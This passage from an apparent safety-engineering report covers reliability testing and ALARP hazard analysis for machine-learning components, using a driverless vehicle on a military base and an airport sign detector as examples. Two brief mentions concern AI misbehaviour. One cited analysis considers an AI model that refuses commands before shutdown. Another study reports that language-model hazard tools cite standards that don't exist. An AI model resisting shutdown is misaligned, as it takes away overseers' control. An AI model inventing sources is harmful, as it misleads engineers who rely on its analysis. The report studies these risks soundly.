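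Good components often fail such a test too. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. One that misses a sign in 50,000 has a 74 per cent chance. Testers can instead use a longer test that allows some misses. About 23,700 approaches with one miss, or 31,500 with two, support the same claim. They have to set the number of allowed misses beforehand, because a team that extends the test after each miss gives itself several chances to pass.

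Waiting for demands to arise in normal use can take years. On the base, people step in front of the vehicle 200 times a year in daylight. Showing that the detector misses no more than one in 1,000 of these people takes 2,995 occasions without a failure, or 15 years of driving.

### Counting images and counting signs

Pai calculates a sample size of 26,393 for the same airport system. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to fall from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data. If $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$, the number of independent samples must be at least

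$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

He sets $\delta$ at 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.012, which is half the gap between the miss rate he requires for single images, 0.1, and the rate at which his formula just reaches the safety objective, 0.124. The two sample sizes look comparable but support different claims:

| | Run without failures | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is | One approach to a sign | One image |
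| The test shows that | The system misses at most one sign in 5,000 | The measured miss rate per image is within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.9% |
| Samples needed | 14,978 | 26,393 |

A tolerance of 1.2 percentage points is reasonable for a rate near 10 per cent, but it is 60 times the permitted rate of missed signs. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so measuring the rate for whole signs to within one in 5,000 using Hoeffding's inequality would take 95 million approaches. Pai acknowledges that the bound is pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation as one way to reduce the sample. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and the same confidence, the approximation would require about 6,800 independent images.

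Neither method allows a test on images to be treated as a test on signs. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images cover about 2,200 approaches. Even if the system confirmed every sign, the testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses at most about one sign in 730, which is nearly seven times the permitted rate.

### Why a large test can contain little information

The formulas above count independent samples, which consecutive video frames are not. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. For $n$ images in groups of $m$,

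$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results for two images in the same group. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. With 12 images of each sign and a correlation of 0.5, the 26,393 images are worth about 4,100 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 2,200, one for each sign.

Street video can be far more repetitive. The test set of MOT16, a public benchmark for pedestrian-tracking software, contains 182,326 labelled appearances of only 759 people, an average of 240 each. Bloomfield and colleagues examined results for a tracker that missed 24 per cent of these appearances. It lost 22 per cent of the people for most of the time they were in view. If the misses had been random, it would have lost almost nobody for that long. They conclude that a detector may keep missing the same people, which casts doubt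 on any gain from looking at several frames.

Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it provides. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of one sign in 5,000. Any one version has a 5 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes, and the team will naturally present that version.

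The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent by the number of versions. For 20 versions, this only doubles the length of the test, to about 30,000 approaches. But the correction works only if the developers learn nothing from each attempt except whether the version passed. If they look at the missed signs and train the next version on similar pictures, success on the same set may show only that they have fixed those particular misses, so they need a fresh set for the final test.

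A test can lose even more of its value if its mix of inputs differs from normal use. On the base, one in 11 of the people who step out does so at dusk. If testers stage 15,000 trials without a miss, but only 100 at dusk and the rest by day, the results are consistent with a detector that is perfect by day and misses 3 per cent of people at dusk. In normal use, this detector would miss one person in 370. The testers can't claim a lower rate than that, and about 1,100 trials without a miss would have supported the same claim if the mix had matched normal use.

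### Weighting failures by how often they matter

Developers can estimate a failure rate for each kind of input and weight it by the operational profile, instead of testing in exact proportion to use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this at a very fine scale. Its model uses four steps to estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input.

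1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two recorded inputs with different correct labels, so that everything inside it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs in use will fall into each cell. Dong and colleagues place a smooth hump over every recorded input and add the humps together, so that cells near many records get a high frequency.
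3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting how many the classifier labels wrongly.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency, and add up the results.

If $w_i$ is the frequency of cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its failure rate, the overall rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

The sum resembles the risk calculation for the base, except that every wrong label counts equally, whatever harm it might do. The uncertainty in each cell's two estimates also contributes to an upper limit on the total.

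Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each described by two numbers and belonging to one of two classes. In the main example, the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. They chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave a grid of 250 by 250. They then repeated the exercise with sparser and denser data:

| Data | Cells | Error on ordinary test set | Average failure rate of cells | Rate weighted by use | Upper limit (97.5% confidence) |
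|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Weighting raised the estimate in the main example by nearly two-thirds because the errors lay near the class boundary, where inputs were also most common. The ordinary test error is much harder to reconcile with the upper limit. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate is a direct estimate of the quantity the model calculates, yet it is almost four times the limit in the main example and nearly ten times the limit in the sparse one.

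Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. The gap could also come from how the method treats empty cells, which contain no recorded data. The method assumes that the classifier's majority answer in an empty cell is correct, so it records no failures there even if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong if such cells exist. The upper limit of 0.490 per cent covers the uncertainty in the estimates but not the possibility that this assumption is wrong, so a reviewer should not accept it without further evidence.

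### The difficulty with images

Dividing the range of each number that describes an input into 250 parts means that every additional number multiplies the count of cells by 250. Two numbers give 62,500 cells and three give more than 15 million. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, which makes far too many cells to list or test.

Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, and they estimate the frequencies in the compressed space. They also test only a random sample of the cells around recorded images. They treat the errors in the frequencies and failure rates as negligible, so the upper limit reflects only the uncertainty from sampling cells.

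On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they estimated a failure rate of 0.047 per cent, against an ordinary test error of 2.35 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the estimate was 31.5 per cent, against a test error of 8.5 per cent. A second CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), had a higher test error of 16.3 per cent but a lower estimated failure rate of 9.7 per cent.

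Which photograph classifier is better therefore depends on which of the two measures is used. The model assumes that every small change to the pixels within a cell is equally likely, but real cameras produce some changes, such as shifts in lighting, more often than others. Developers would need evidence about the disturbances that occur in service before choosing the second classifier based on its estimate.

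Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that identifies pipes, gas tanks and four other objects. They compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight. Adversarial training reduced the detector's mAP, the average detection score, from 0.92 to 0.85, but also reduced the estimated failure rate. On a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, mAP fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and average precision for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall.

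These estimates cover only whether the component labels an object correctly. They don't cover the object's position, the timing of the detection or tracking from frame to frame, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work. The result is also a rate per random input, so converting it to a rate per demand raises the same problem of clustered misses as Pai's limit for single images.

### Using what the assessors already believe

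The figure of 15,000 approaches applies when the testers know nothing about the system beforehand. Usually they have results from earlier tests, records of how the developers worked, and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines such prior knowledge with new results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires assessors to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and few could justify those probabilities.

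*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only how confident they are that the software meets an engineering target. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any set of beliefs consistent with that statement would give after the test.

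Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the airport system misses no more than one sign in 50,000, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than one in 5,000. A run without failures favours low failure rates, so the most sceptical consistent beliefs make the good case as bad as possible and the bad case as good as possible. They place the 90 per cent at exactly one in 50,000, and the remaining 10 per cent just above one in 5,000. If $a$ is the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ the engineering target and $b$ the claimed limit, the confidence after $n$ failure-free demands is

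$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Each demand without a failure shrinks the second term of the denominator faster than the first, so confidence rises. The number of demands needed depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior confidence in one miss per 50,000 | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | None |

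An assessor who starts at 90 per cent needs less than a third of the original 15,000 approaches. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no test, so the evidence behind the prior figure has to support the entire claim. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the prior on independent test results, the rigour of development, comparable systems and formal methods for questioning experts. If several prior figures are defensible, assessors should repeat the calculation with each. They can't use the same test results both to set the prior and to update it.

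*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists other starting points, such as a stated confidence that the system never fails or that it will pass a given number of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another.

A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the assessor who starts at 90 per cent also believes that no such system could miss fewer than one sign in a million. One missed sign would then increase the required test from 4,200 approaches to about 30,400, because the most sceptical view is now that a good system would be almost perfect and would hardly ever miss a sign. Without any lower limit on the failure rate, no amount of further success would restore the assessor's confidence.

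Salako and Muhammad find a similar effect when an assessor knows whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, one failure permanently reduces the conservative confidence to zero, because a sceptic can hold that a good system never makes that kind of error. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a separate lower limit for each kind. If the records don't show which kind of failure occurred, the same calculation may give a higher confidence than the full facts would justify. Testers should therefore record the type of every failure as well as the number of failures.

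### What road mileage can show

A vehicle's road record avoids the step from images to demands, but the recorded events must still be relevant to the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues base their 95 per cent limit of 89 crashes per million miles on 110 takeovers by human drivers in 1.4 million miles. This evidence is weak mainly because a takeover is not a crash. More miles would hardly change the result, since the measured rate is 79 per million and the allowance for chance adds only about ten.

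Some takeovers prevent a collision, and others happen because the driver feels uneasy or the software is unsure. Simulations by Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, suggested that about one in five of the takeovers its drivers started would otherwise have ended in a collision. Applying that share to every takeover gives about 16 crashes per million miles. This is higher than both averages that Bloomfield and colleagues quote for ordinary American cars, about 2 and 4.7 crashes per million miles.

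Such figures come from public reports that California requires from companies that test on its roads. The reports don't show what kinds of road the vehicles used, and quiet motorways produce fewer takeovers than crowded streets. Drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a vehicle, and some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary. The lowest takeover rate reported by any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but changes in roads, driver trust or reporting could account for some of the fall. The reports also omit sensor failures that other parts of the vehicle corrected.

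Operators of driverless fleets can count crashes directly. Twelve crashes in ten million miles, for example, would show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet crashes less than twice per million miles. A comparison with ordinary cars is fair only if both crash rates cover the same kinds of road and use the same definition of a crash.

Death rates are much harder to assess because deaths are so rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a rate of one failure in 100 million miles to represent the average human driver, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system matches it would take 300 million failure-free miles. According to *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation, mileage alone cannot feasibly demonstrate safety against such rare events.

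### Restricted early operation

Makers can gather evidence while a system is in service and limit the harm a failure would do. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited deployment where there is little established practice, and a staged roll-out after changes. On the base, the vehicle might first run only by day and at walking pace.

This still exposes people to a detector that nobody has shown to be good enough. If it misses one person in 1,000, the 2,995 occasions needed to support that rate will include about three misses on average. At normal speed, where 30 per cent of misses cause an injury, the makers should expect 0.9 injuries. If walking pace cut the chance of injury to 1 per cent, they would expect 0.03 injuries. The person responsible for the risk must accept that figure before the trial starts, along with the possibility that the detector is worse than expected.

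The makers can limit this possibility by expanding in stages. After $n$ occasions without a miss, the true rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. A team with 3,000 such occasions can allow 300 more and expect at most 0.3 misses among them. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict failure-free operation for a limited period. Each successful period justifies a stronger prediction for the next.

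Restrictions that make a trial safer also make it less like normal use. At walking pace, the camera takes many more pictures of each person before the vehicle arrives, so the detector has more chances to find them. Success at that speed doesn't show that the vehicle would detect people in time at 20 miles an hour. To remove the speed limit, the makers need further evidence, such as recordings made while a person drives at the higher speed and the detector runs without controlling the brakes.

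Someone also has to establish what the right output was. If the detector misses a person who then steps aside, there is no accident to report. If the vehicle brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the data recorded before the vehicle intervened to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, although the answer then depends on the simulation. Without this kind of review, many failures may go uncounted during a long period without accidents.

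### Retraining and changed conditions

Retraining produces a different component. Correcting one error can introduce another in a kind of scene the developers didn't intend to affect, and they can't tell from the new network's internal values which earlier results still hold. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to support a reliability claim about a machine-learning component with results from previous versions. They expect developers to run tests to confirm that a new version performs at least as well as the old one, and to do some road testing of every version.

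Frequent updates can therefore prevent evidence from accumulating. If the makers retrain the detector every month, each version meets about 18 people stepping out before the next replaces it. Even if a version detects all 18, the makers can conclude only that it misses no more than 15 per cent of people stepping out. Leaving a known fault in place may be more dangerous than updating, so the makers have to compare the two risks.

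Recorded data can reduce the cost of testing. If the developers have kept the video of 15,000 approaches to airport signs, they can run a new version on all of it without moving an aircraft. But once they have trained on the signs that earlier versions missed, the recordings are no longer a fresh test. Recordings are also less useful for testing a complete vehicle, because a version that brakes earlier would have changed what the camera recorded next.

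Changed conditions can make old evidence unrepresentative even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue into spring and summer. The proposed method uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine the earlier record with new results, if the assessor has reason to believe the new conditions are no worse than the old. This reduces new testing but doesn't eliminate it. The makers of the vehicle on the base could argue that conditions are no worse when moving from winter to summer, but for a move from summer to winter, with more driving at dusk, they would have to collect new evidence.

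## Finding the possible design controls

Makers can apply the ALARP test only to controls that someone has thought of. Suppose the makers of the vehicle on the base fit a lamp, reject a thermal camera as too expensive, and never consider a lower speed limit after sunset. Both decisions may be correct, but the risk is still not ALARP, because the speed limit would reduce it further at almost no cost. A reviewer who checked only the cost figures would not notice the missing control.

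The list should therefore include controls that the makers expect to reject. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the hazard log, a project's running record of its hazards, ends up containing only the controls the makers implement. A reviewer can't tell from the log alone whether the makers rejected the thermal camera or overlooked it.

### The session

The team starts with the known hazards and their causes. It also needs a description of the conditions the vehicle is meant for, the criteria for judging risk, and incident reports and checklists from similar projects. Old checklists may need changes if they were written for vehicles with a driver. Simulations can reveal unexpected failures, but someone then has to work out whether each came from biased training data, a slow response or an ordinary bug.

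Bloomfield and colleagues want end users to help find the possible controls, along with safety engineers and specialists in autonomous systems and in the particular type of machine learning used. For example, a user might know that staff cross the road to the canteen at dusk, and a developer might know that the training set contains few pictures taken at dusk.

For each cause, the team looks for controls, ideally ones that remove the cause. Operating procedures are less useful here than on a crewed vehicle because there is no operator to follow them. Someone could watch the vehicle remotely, but that person would need training and could not prevent every accident. The team keeps minutes and a list of potential controls, with a note on how effective and feasible each is likely to be. These notes simplify the later ALARP argument.

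The basic check is whether the team has looked for possible controls for every identified cause. In a table with one row per cause, the team can write "none found" where a search failed, so that a blank row means nobody looked. This check cannot reveal a cause that is missing from the table, and it can overlook controls that don't belong to any one cause, such as more reliable parts.

### Structured ways to prompt ideas

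A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of a design. In a chemical plant, "less" applied to the flow in a pipe might suggest a blockage. A team could apply the same words to the people detector:

| Guide word | Training data | Camera image | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No pictures taken at dusk | The camera sends nothing | No report of a person who is there |
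| Less | Few people in dark clothing | The picture is too dark | The person's score falls below the threshold |
| More | Far more empty roads than people | Glare from low sun | A report of a person who isn't there |
| Other than | A labeller marked a person as a post | A reflection in a wet road | The right person in the wrong place |
| Late | The pictures predate a new uniform | The picture arrives after a delay | The first report comes at five metres |

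Many entries immediately suggest a control. For example, if pictures can arrive late, the software can check each one's timestamp. Dong and colleagues combine an extended HAZOP with fault trees, so the same analysis also produces numerical targets for the machine-learning component.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of parts, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command, what receives it, and what feedback returns. Third, they look for unsafe control actions by asking what would happen if each command were absent, wrong, badly timed, out of order,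 too long or too short. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might occur.

In the base design, the vehicle's computer might fail to brake for a person, brake hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon because the detector briefly stopped detecting the person. A study of the detector alone could easily miss the last failure. One possible control is to keep the brakes on until the road has looked clear for two seconds.

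Analysts can treat commands from people in the same way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a table of unsafe actions by an engineer who can shut down a running AI model. They include shutting the model down too late, after it has refused several commands, and too early, before it is clear that the model is unresponsive.

In a bow-tie diagram, analysts draw the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and the possible harms on the right, with controls as barriers along the connecting lines. Burton adapts the idea to machine learning. Design controls, such as better training data, act on the causes of a model's weaknesses, while operational controls stop the remaining errors from causing harm. He also has analysts record whatever could weaken each control. For instance, more dusk pictures would help the detector, but people step out at dusk only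 about 20 times a year on the base, so the makers would have to stage most of the scenes.

### From one cause to a list of controls

In the earlier calculation for the base, the detector missed one in 50 of the people who stepped out at dusk, which led to 0.20 injuries a year. "Misses people at dusk" is too vague to work with. Burton would refine the requirement to detect a pedestrian by specifying what counts as a pedestrian and how far away or well hidden a person must be before the detector may miss them. Suppose the team does this and finds that most misses involve people in dark clothing more than 15 metres away, and the rest happen when the vehicle drives towards a low sun.

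Hong and colleagues distinguish four ways for a control to work. It can prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to end in a loss, or make the loss less severe. Here the hazard is the vehicle moving towards a person the detector has missed, and the team might produce this list:

| Effect | Candidate control | Point to note |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the hazard | Stop running before sunset | Evening deliveries need another vehicle |
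| | Close the road to people on foot at dusk | Some people will ignore the closure |
| Makes it less likely | Lamp | No help against low sun |
| | More dusk pictures in training | May change performance by day |
| | Separate model for low light | Needs a reliable switch between models |
| | Lower detection threshold after sunset | More false alarms and sudden braking |
| | Thermal camera | Weaker when the road is as warm as a person |
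| Makes injury less likely | Lower speed limit | Longer journeys |
| | Warning sound | People may get used to it |
| | Radar that can brake the vehicle by itself | May brake for harmless objects |
| Makes injury less severe | Padded front | No help if the wheels run over someone |

The lamp, the low-light model and the thermal camera all deal with darkness, but going back through the causes shows that a driver facing a setting sun has too much light. A sensor that measures the general light level could read normal then. The team needs another control for glare, such as software that stops the vehicle when much of the picture is pure white, or a timetable that avoids driving west in the evening.

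### Adelard's candidates

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several controls for any machine-learning component and divide them into design improvements and quality improvements. The design improvements are ensembles, additional network layers and self-monitoring. In an ensemble, one model may find a person another has missed, but this helps little if all the models learned from the same pictures and fail on the same people. Extra layers let a network learn finer distinctions if the training data contain them, but may slow the network down. A self-monitoring component estimates how far its own output can be trusted.

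The quality improvements are static analysis of machine-learning libraries, trusted components and more testing. Static analysis means examining program code without running it. It might find a memory error in the library that runs the network, but it would not show whether the network has learned to recognise people at dusk. A trusted component, such as a library with a long record of safe use, also protects mainly against ordinary software faults. More testing reduces the makers' uncertainty about the risk, but it lowers the risk only if they act on the results.

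The quality improvements are therefore weak candidates for fixing the dusk problem. They still belong on the list because the detector could also fail through a software fault, which extra lighting would not prevent.

The makers can also restrict operation, for example to daylight or walking pace. Unlike most of the design improvements, this requires no retraining, so it is a useful fallback when the technical controls are slow or expensive.

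### Monitors

A monitor lets the makers rely less on the part that is hardest to assure, provided the monitor is simpler than that part. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitors in their main example because they need more confidence in a monitor than in the component it checks. They describe three kinds of monitor.

An environment monitor checks whether conditions are ones the component can handle. The simplest is a photocell that detects poor light. Subtler differences, such as an unfamiliar kind of street, are harder to measure. One method trains the network to output a confidence value $c$ with each prediction $P$. During training, the developers score the network on

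$$cP + (1-c)T$$

where $T$ is the correct answer. When the network is likely to be wrong, it scores better by reporting low confidence, because the formula then moves its prediction towards the truth. A penalty for low confidence stops it from doing this every time. The resulting value is not a probability, so the developers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and must find it again whenever they change the model.

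A health monitor checks the component's internal state for signs of stress. One example from Bloomfield and colleagues is attribution-based confidence. The software makes many copies of an image, mainly altering the features that most affected the answer, and counts how many copies still produce that answer. If only 60 per cent do, the answer is fragile. The method works on any model without retraining, but it is unsuitable for recognising an unfamiliar environment, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every copy.

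A behaviour monitor checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits. It could reject a report of a person four metres tall, or of one who moved 50 metres between two pictures. The limits may have to change with conditions, as a safe speed does in bad weather.

When a monitor finds a problem, ordinary software carries out a recovery action, such as slowing down, stopping for a while, correcting the course or abandoning the trip. A monitor is feasible only if the makers can define a region of operation that is safe, useful, and easier to assure than the component. The monitor must also detect departures from that region early enough for the recovery to work.

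A behaviour monitor fails the first condition for missed pedestrians. "Nobody there" is a normal output, correct for most of the day, so no limit on the output can distinguish an empty road from a missed person. The monitor would have to find the person itself, and if simple software could do that, the makers would not need the network. Small changes in an image can also switch the output between two permitted answers without crossing any limit. Monitoring the light level is much more practical, but it stops the vehicle in all poor light, even when the detector would have worked.

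Where no single sensor and monitor are good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing all the sensors with a prediction from the vehicle's own model of its surroundings. If one camera's reading differs from the prediction, the camera is probably wrong, but if most sensors' readings differ, something has probably changed on the road. The method can also keep track of people who disappear behind a parked lorry. It still depends on the sensors not failing together, and they may all fail to recognise an object that was absent from all their training data.

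### Controls that cause failures, and searches that find nothing

Participants in the workshops that reviewed the Adelard templates objected that a control may introduce new failures. In response, the report calls for every control to be reviewed for secondary failures. On the base, an oversensitive photocell might stop the vehicle in the shadow of a building, and the lorry behind might run into it. A monitor that shares the detector's camera will lose its view at the same moment as the detector, so the makers may need a different type of sensor and a separate computer. Two controls can also conflict. For example, a bright lamp could keep the photocell from detecting nightfall.

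STPA deals with this by repeating the analysis once the new controls are in the diagram. Hong and colleagues repeated it for an imaginary app that recommends hiking trails. They had added a dashboard to show when the app was performing badly, and in the second pass they found that nobody was responsible for checking it.

A second objection is that the team may find no feasible control. Besides limiting deployment or not deploying, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest fundamentally redesigning the system and reassessing whether the risk is tolerable. They also suggest adding a monitor, but a monitor is itself a design control, so this amounts to searching again. If the risk is already tolerable, finding no feasible control could satisfy the ALARP test because nothing practicable remains to be done, though a reviewer would then want to know how thoroughly the team had searched.

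### How complete such sessions are

Groups that talk as they generate ideas do worse than most people expect. Psychologists compare them with "nominal groups", the same number of people working alone, whose ideas the researchers pool afterwards. *Facing the brainstorming theory* traces the comparison to a 1958 experiment by Taylor and colleagues. *Focus versus nominal group interviews* compared groups of five, seven and ten on ideas for improving customer service, and the nominal groups produced significantly more suggestions than the focus groups.

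In *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting*, Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson (2008) tested employees on a difficult problem from their own organisation. Over four days, some exchanged ideas by computer while others worked alone. Those working alone produced at least as many ideas, and raters judged their ideas better. None of these experiments involved safety controls, but they give a reason to have each person write a list of possible controls before the discussion starts.

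Structure appears to matter more. *Unstructured brainstorming is not enough* (Kobo-Greenhut et al., 2019) compared team brainstorming with a checklist for 22 hospital processes. The checklist had four categories of hazard, which the analysts applied to every step of a process. Brainstorming found an estimated 44 per cent of the hazards in administrative processes and 31 per cent in medical ones, while the checklist found about 99 per cent in both. The 99 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because the total can include only hazards that somebody eventually found, so a hazard that both methods missed would not lower either score.

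Biologists have the same difficulty when they count animals they can't all see. They catch and tag some, release them, and look at how many in a second catch have tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this to two contractors competing for the same Ministry of Defence contract. Both contractors worked from the same requirement, and each spent about 350 hours on the early safety work. If the contractors find $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards, of which $N_{12}$ are the same, the estimated total is

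$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

Safety auditors matched the two lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

At the midpoint, the second contractor had found only 22 of the first contractor's 45 hazards. By the end, each had found more than 85 per cent of the other's, but one had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, neither of which is an obscure hazard. The contractors also disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards they shared. In two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic.

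The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Some of the mismatches between the lists came from differences between the two designs, and these raise the estimate. Earlier tests by Suokas, summarised by Caseley and colleagues, used accident records instead, and HAZOP had found 71 per cent of the hazards in those records. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

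These studies counted hazards, but the makers could use the same method on controls by asking two teams to work separately on the dusk problem. If one team lists 12 controls and the other lists 10, with eight in common, they have found 14 controls, and the formula gives an estimated total of 15. If they have only four in common, they have found 18 out of an estimated 30, which is a good reason to hold another session.

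### Language models as assistants

Language models are an obvious aid for such a laborious method because they can fill in a hazard table within minutes. In an early test, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking. They judged it inadequate without human intervention but thought a carefully designed collaboration with people might outperform human experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in unaided analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

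Two later studies of models from that period examined controls as well as hazards. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o on the trail app. It produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, and then 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard they explored. They found that some controls were useful ideas they might not have considered, but others were impractical or too weak. They didn't compare the list with one from experts. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on a plant diagram. The worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Most of the proposed safeguards were procedures for people to follow, which would be of little use on a vehicle with no operator.

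Newer models still have trouble with the details of a situation. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases from real car projects. In every case the car produced drive force the driver had not requested, while the road, weather, speeds and traffic varied. The models were nearly always right about who was at risk, and Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of the hazards as plausible. But on a scale from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the event unfolds. A typical answer left out that the road ran downhill. Such an omission matters in a session on controls because people will not propose a control for a cause that nobody has written down.

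The models were also poor at rating risk. GPT-5.5 did best, with a score of 0.261 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.171 for a few simple rules. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. They rated 41.0 per cent of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9 per cent.

Software around the model can force it to be systematic. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every command and every type of unsafe action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees a full table, but the model also draws up the list of commands, so any command it omits gets no entries. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a long table is not in itself evidence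 of a thorough search. Tetteh and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the tool itself, and they warn that such tools can cite standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test.

The stage at which people use a model may matter as much as which model they choose. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their effort checking its contents and too little looking for omissions. He estimates, without measurements, that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort. He compares four arrangements: people review an AI draft; people and AI work separately and merge their results; AI handles only formatting and similar tasks; or people finish their own analysis and then ask the AI to find gaps.

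Siddique's theory supports keeping AI suggestions out of the first analysis, which fits the evidence that people produce more ideas alone. On the base, each team member would list controls for the dusk problem before anyone consulted a model. The model's list could then serve as a second catch in the tagging method. However, two language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same controls, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the list is complete.

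## Good practice and the people qualified to judge it

To judge which of the possible controls the makers ought to fit, British regulators usually start with what competent organisations already do about the same hazard, rather than with a calculation. They call the accepted measures good practice.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, settles the great majority of cases by reference to good practice. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors (updated July 2024), defines good practice as standards of risk control that HSE has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law". HSE arrives at these standards through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions and suppliers. An employer who follows the relevant standard properly will rarely have to calculate anything, but one who prefers another method must show that it controls the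 risk at least as well.

Good practice of this kind covers much of the vehicle's risk on the military base. Employers have long used barriers and marked crossings to keep lorries away from pedestrians, so an inspector can compare the base with other sites and say what is missing. The detector is much harder to judge this way.

HSE also warns its staff against treating the best available control as the legal minimum. A stricter standard adopted by a few firms does not become good practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. So if one driverless-car company fitted three kinds of sensor, the makers on the base would not have to do the same, but they would have good reason to add the idea to their list.

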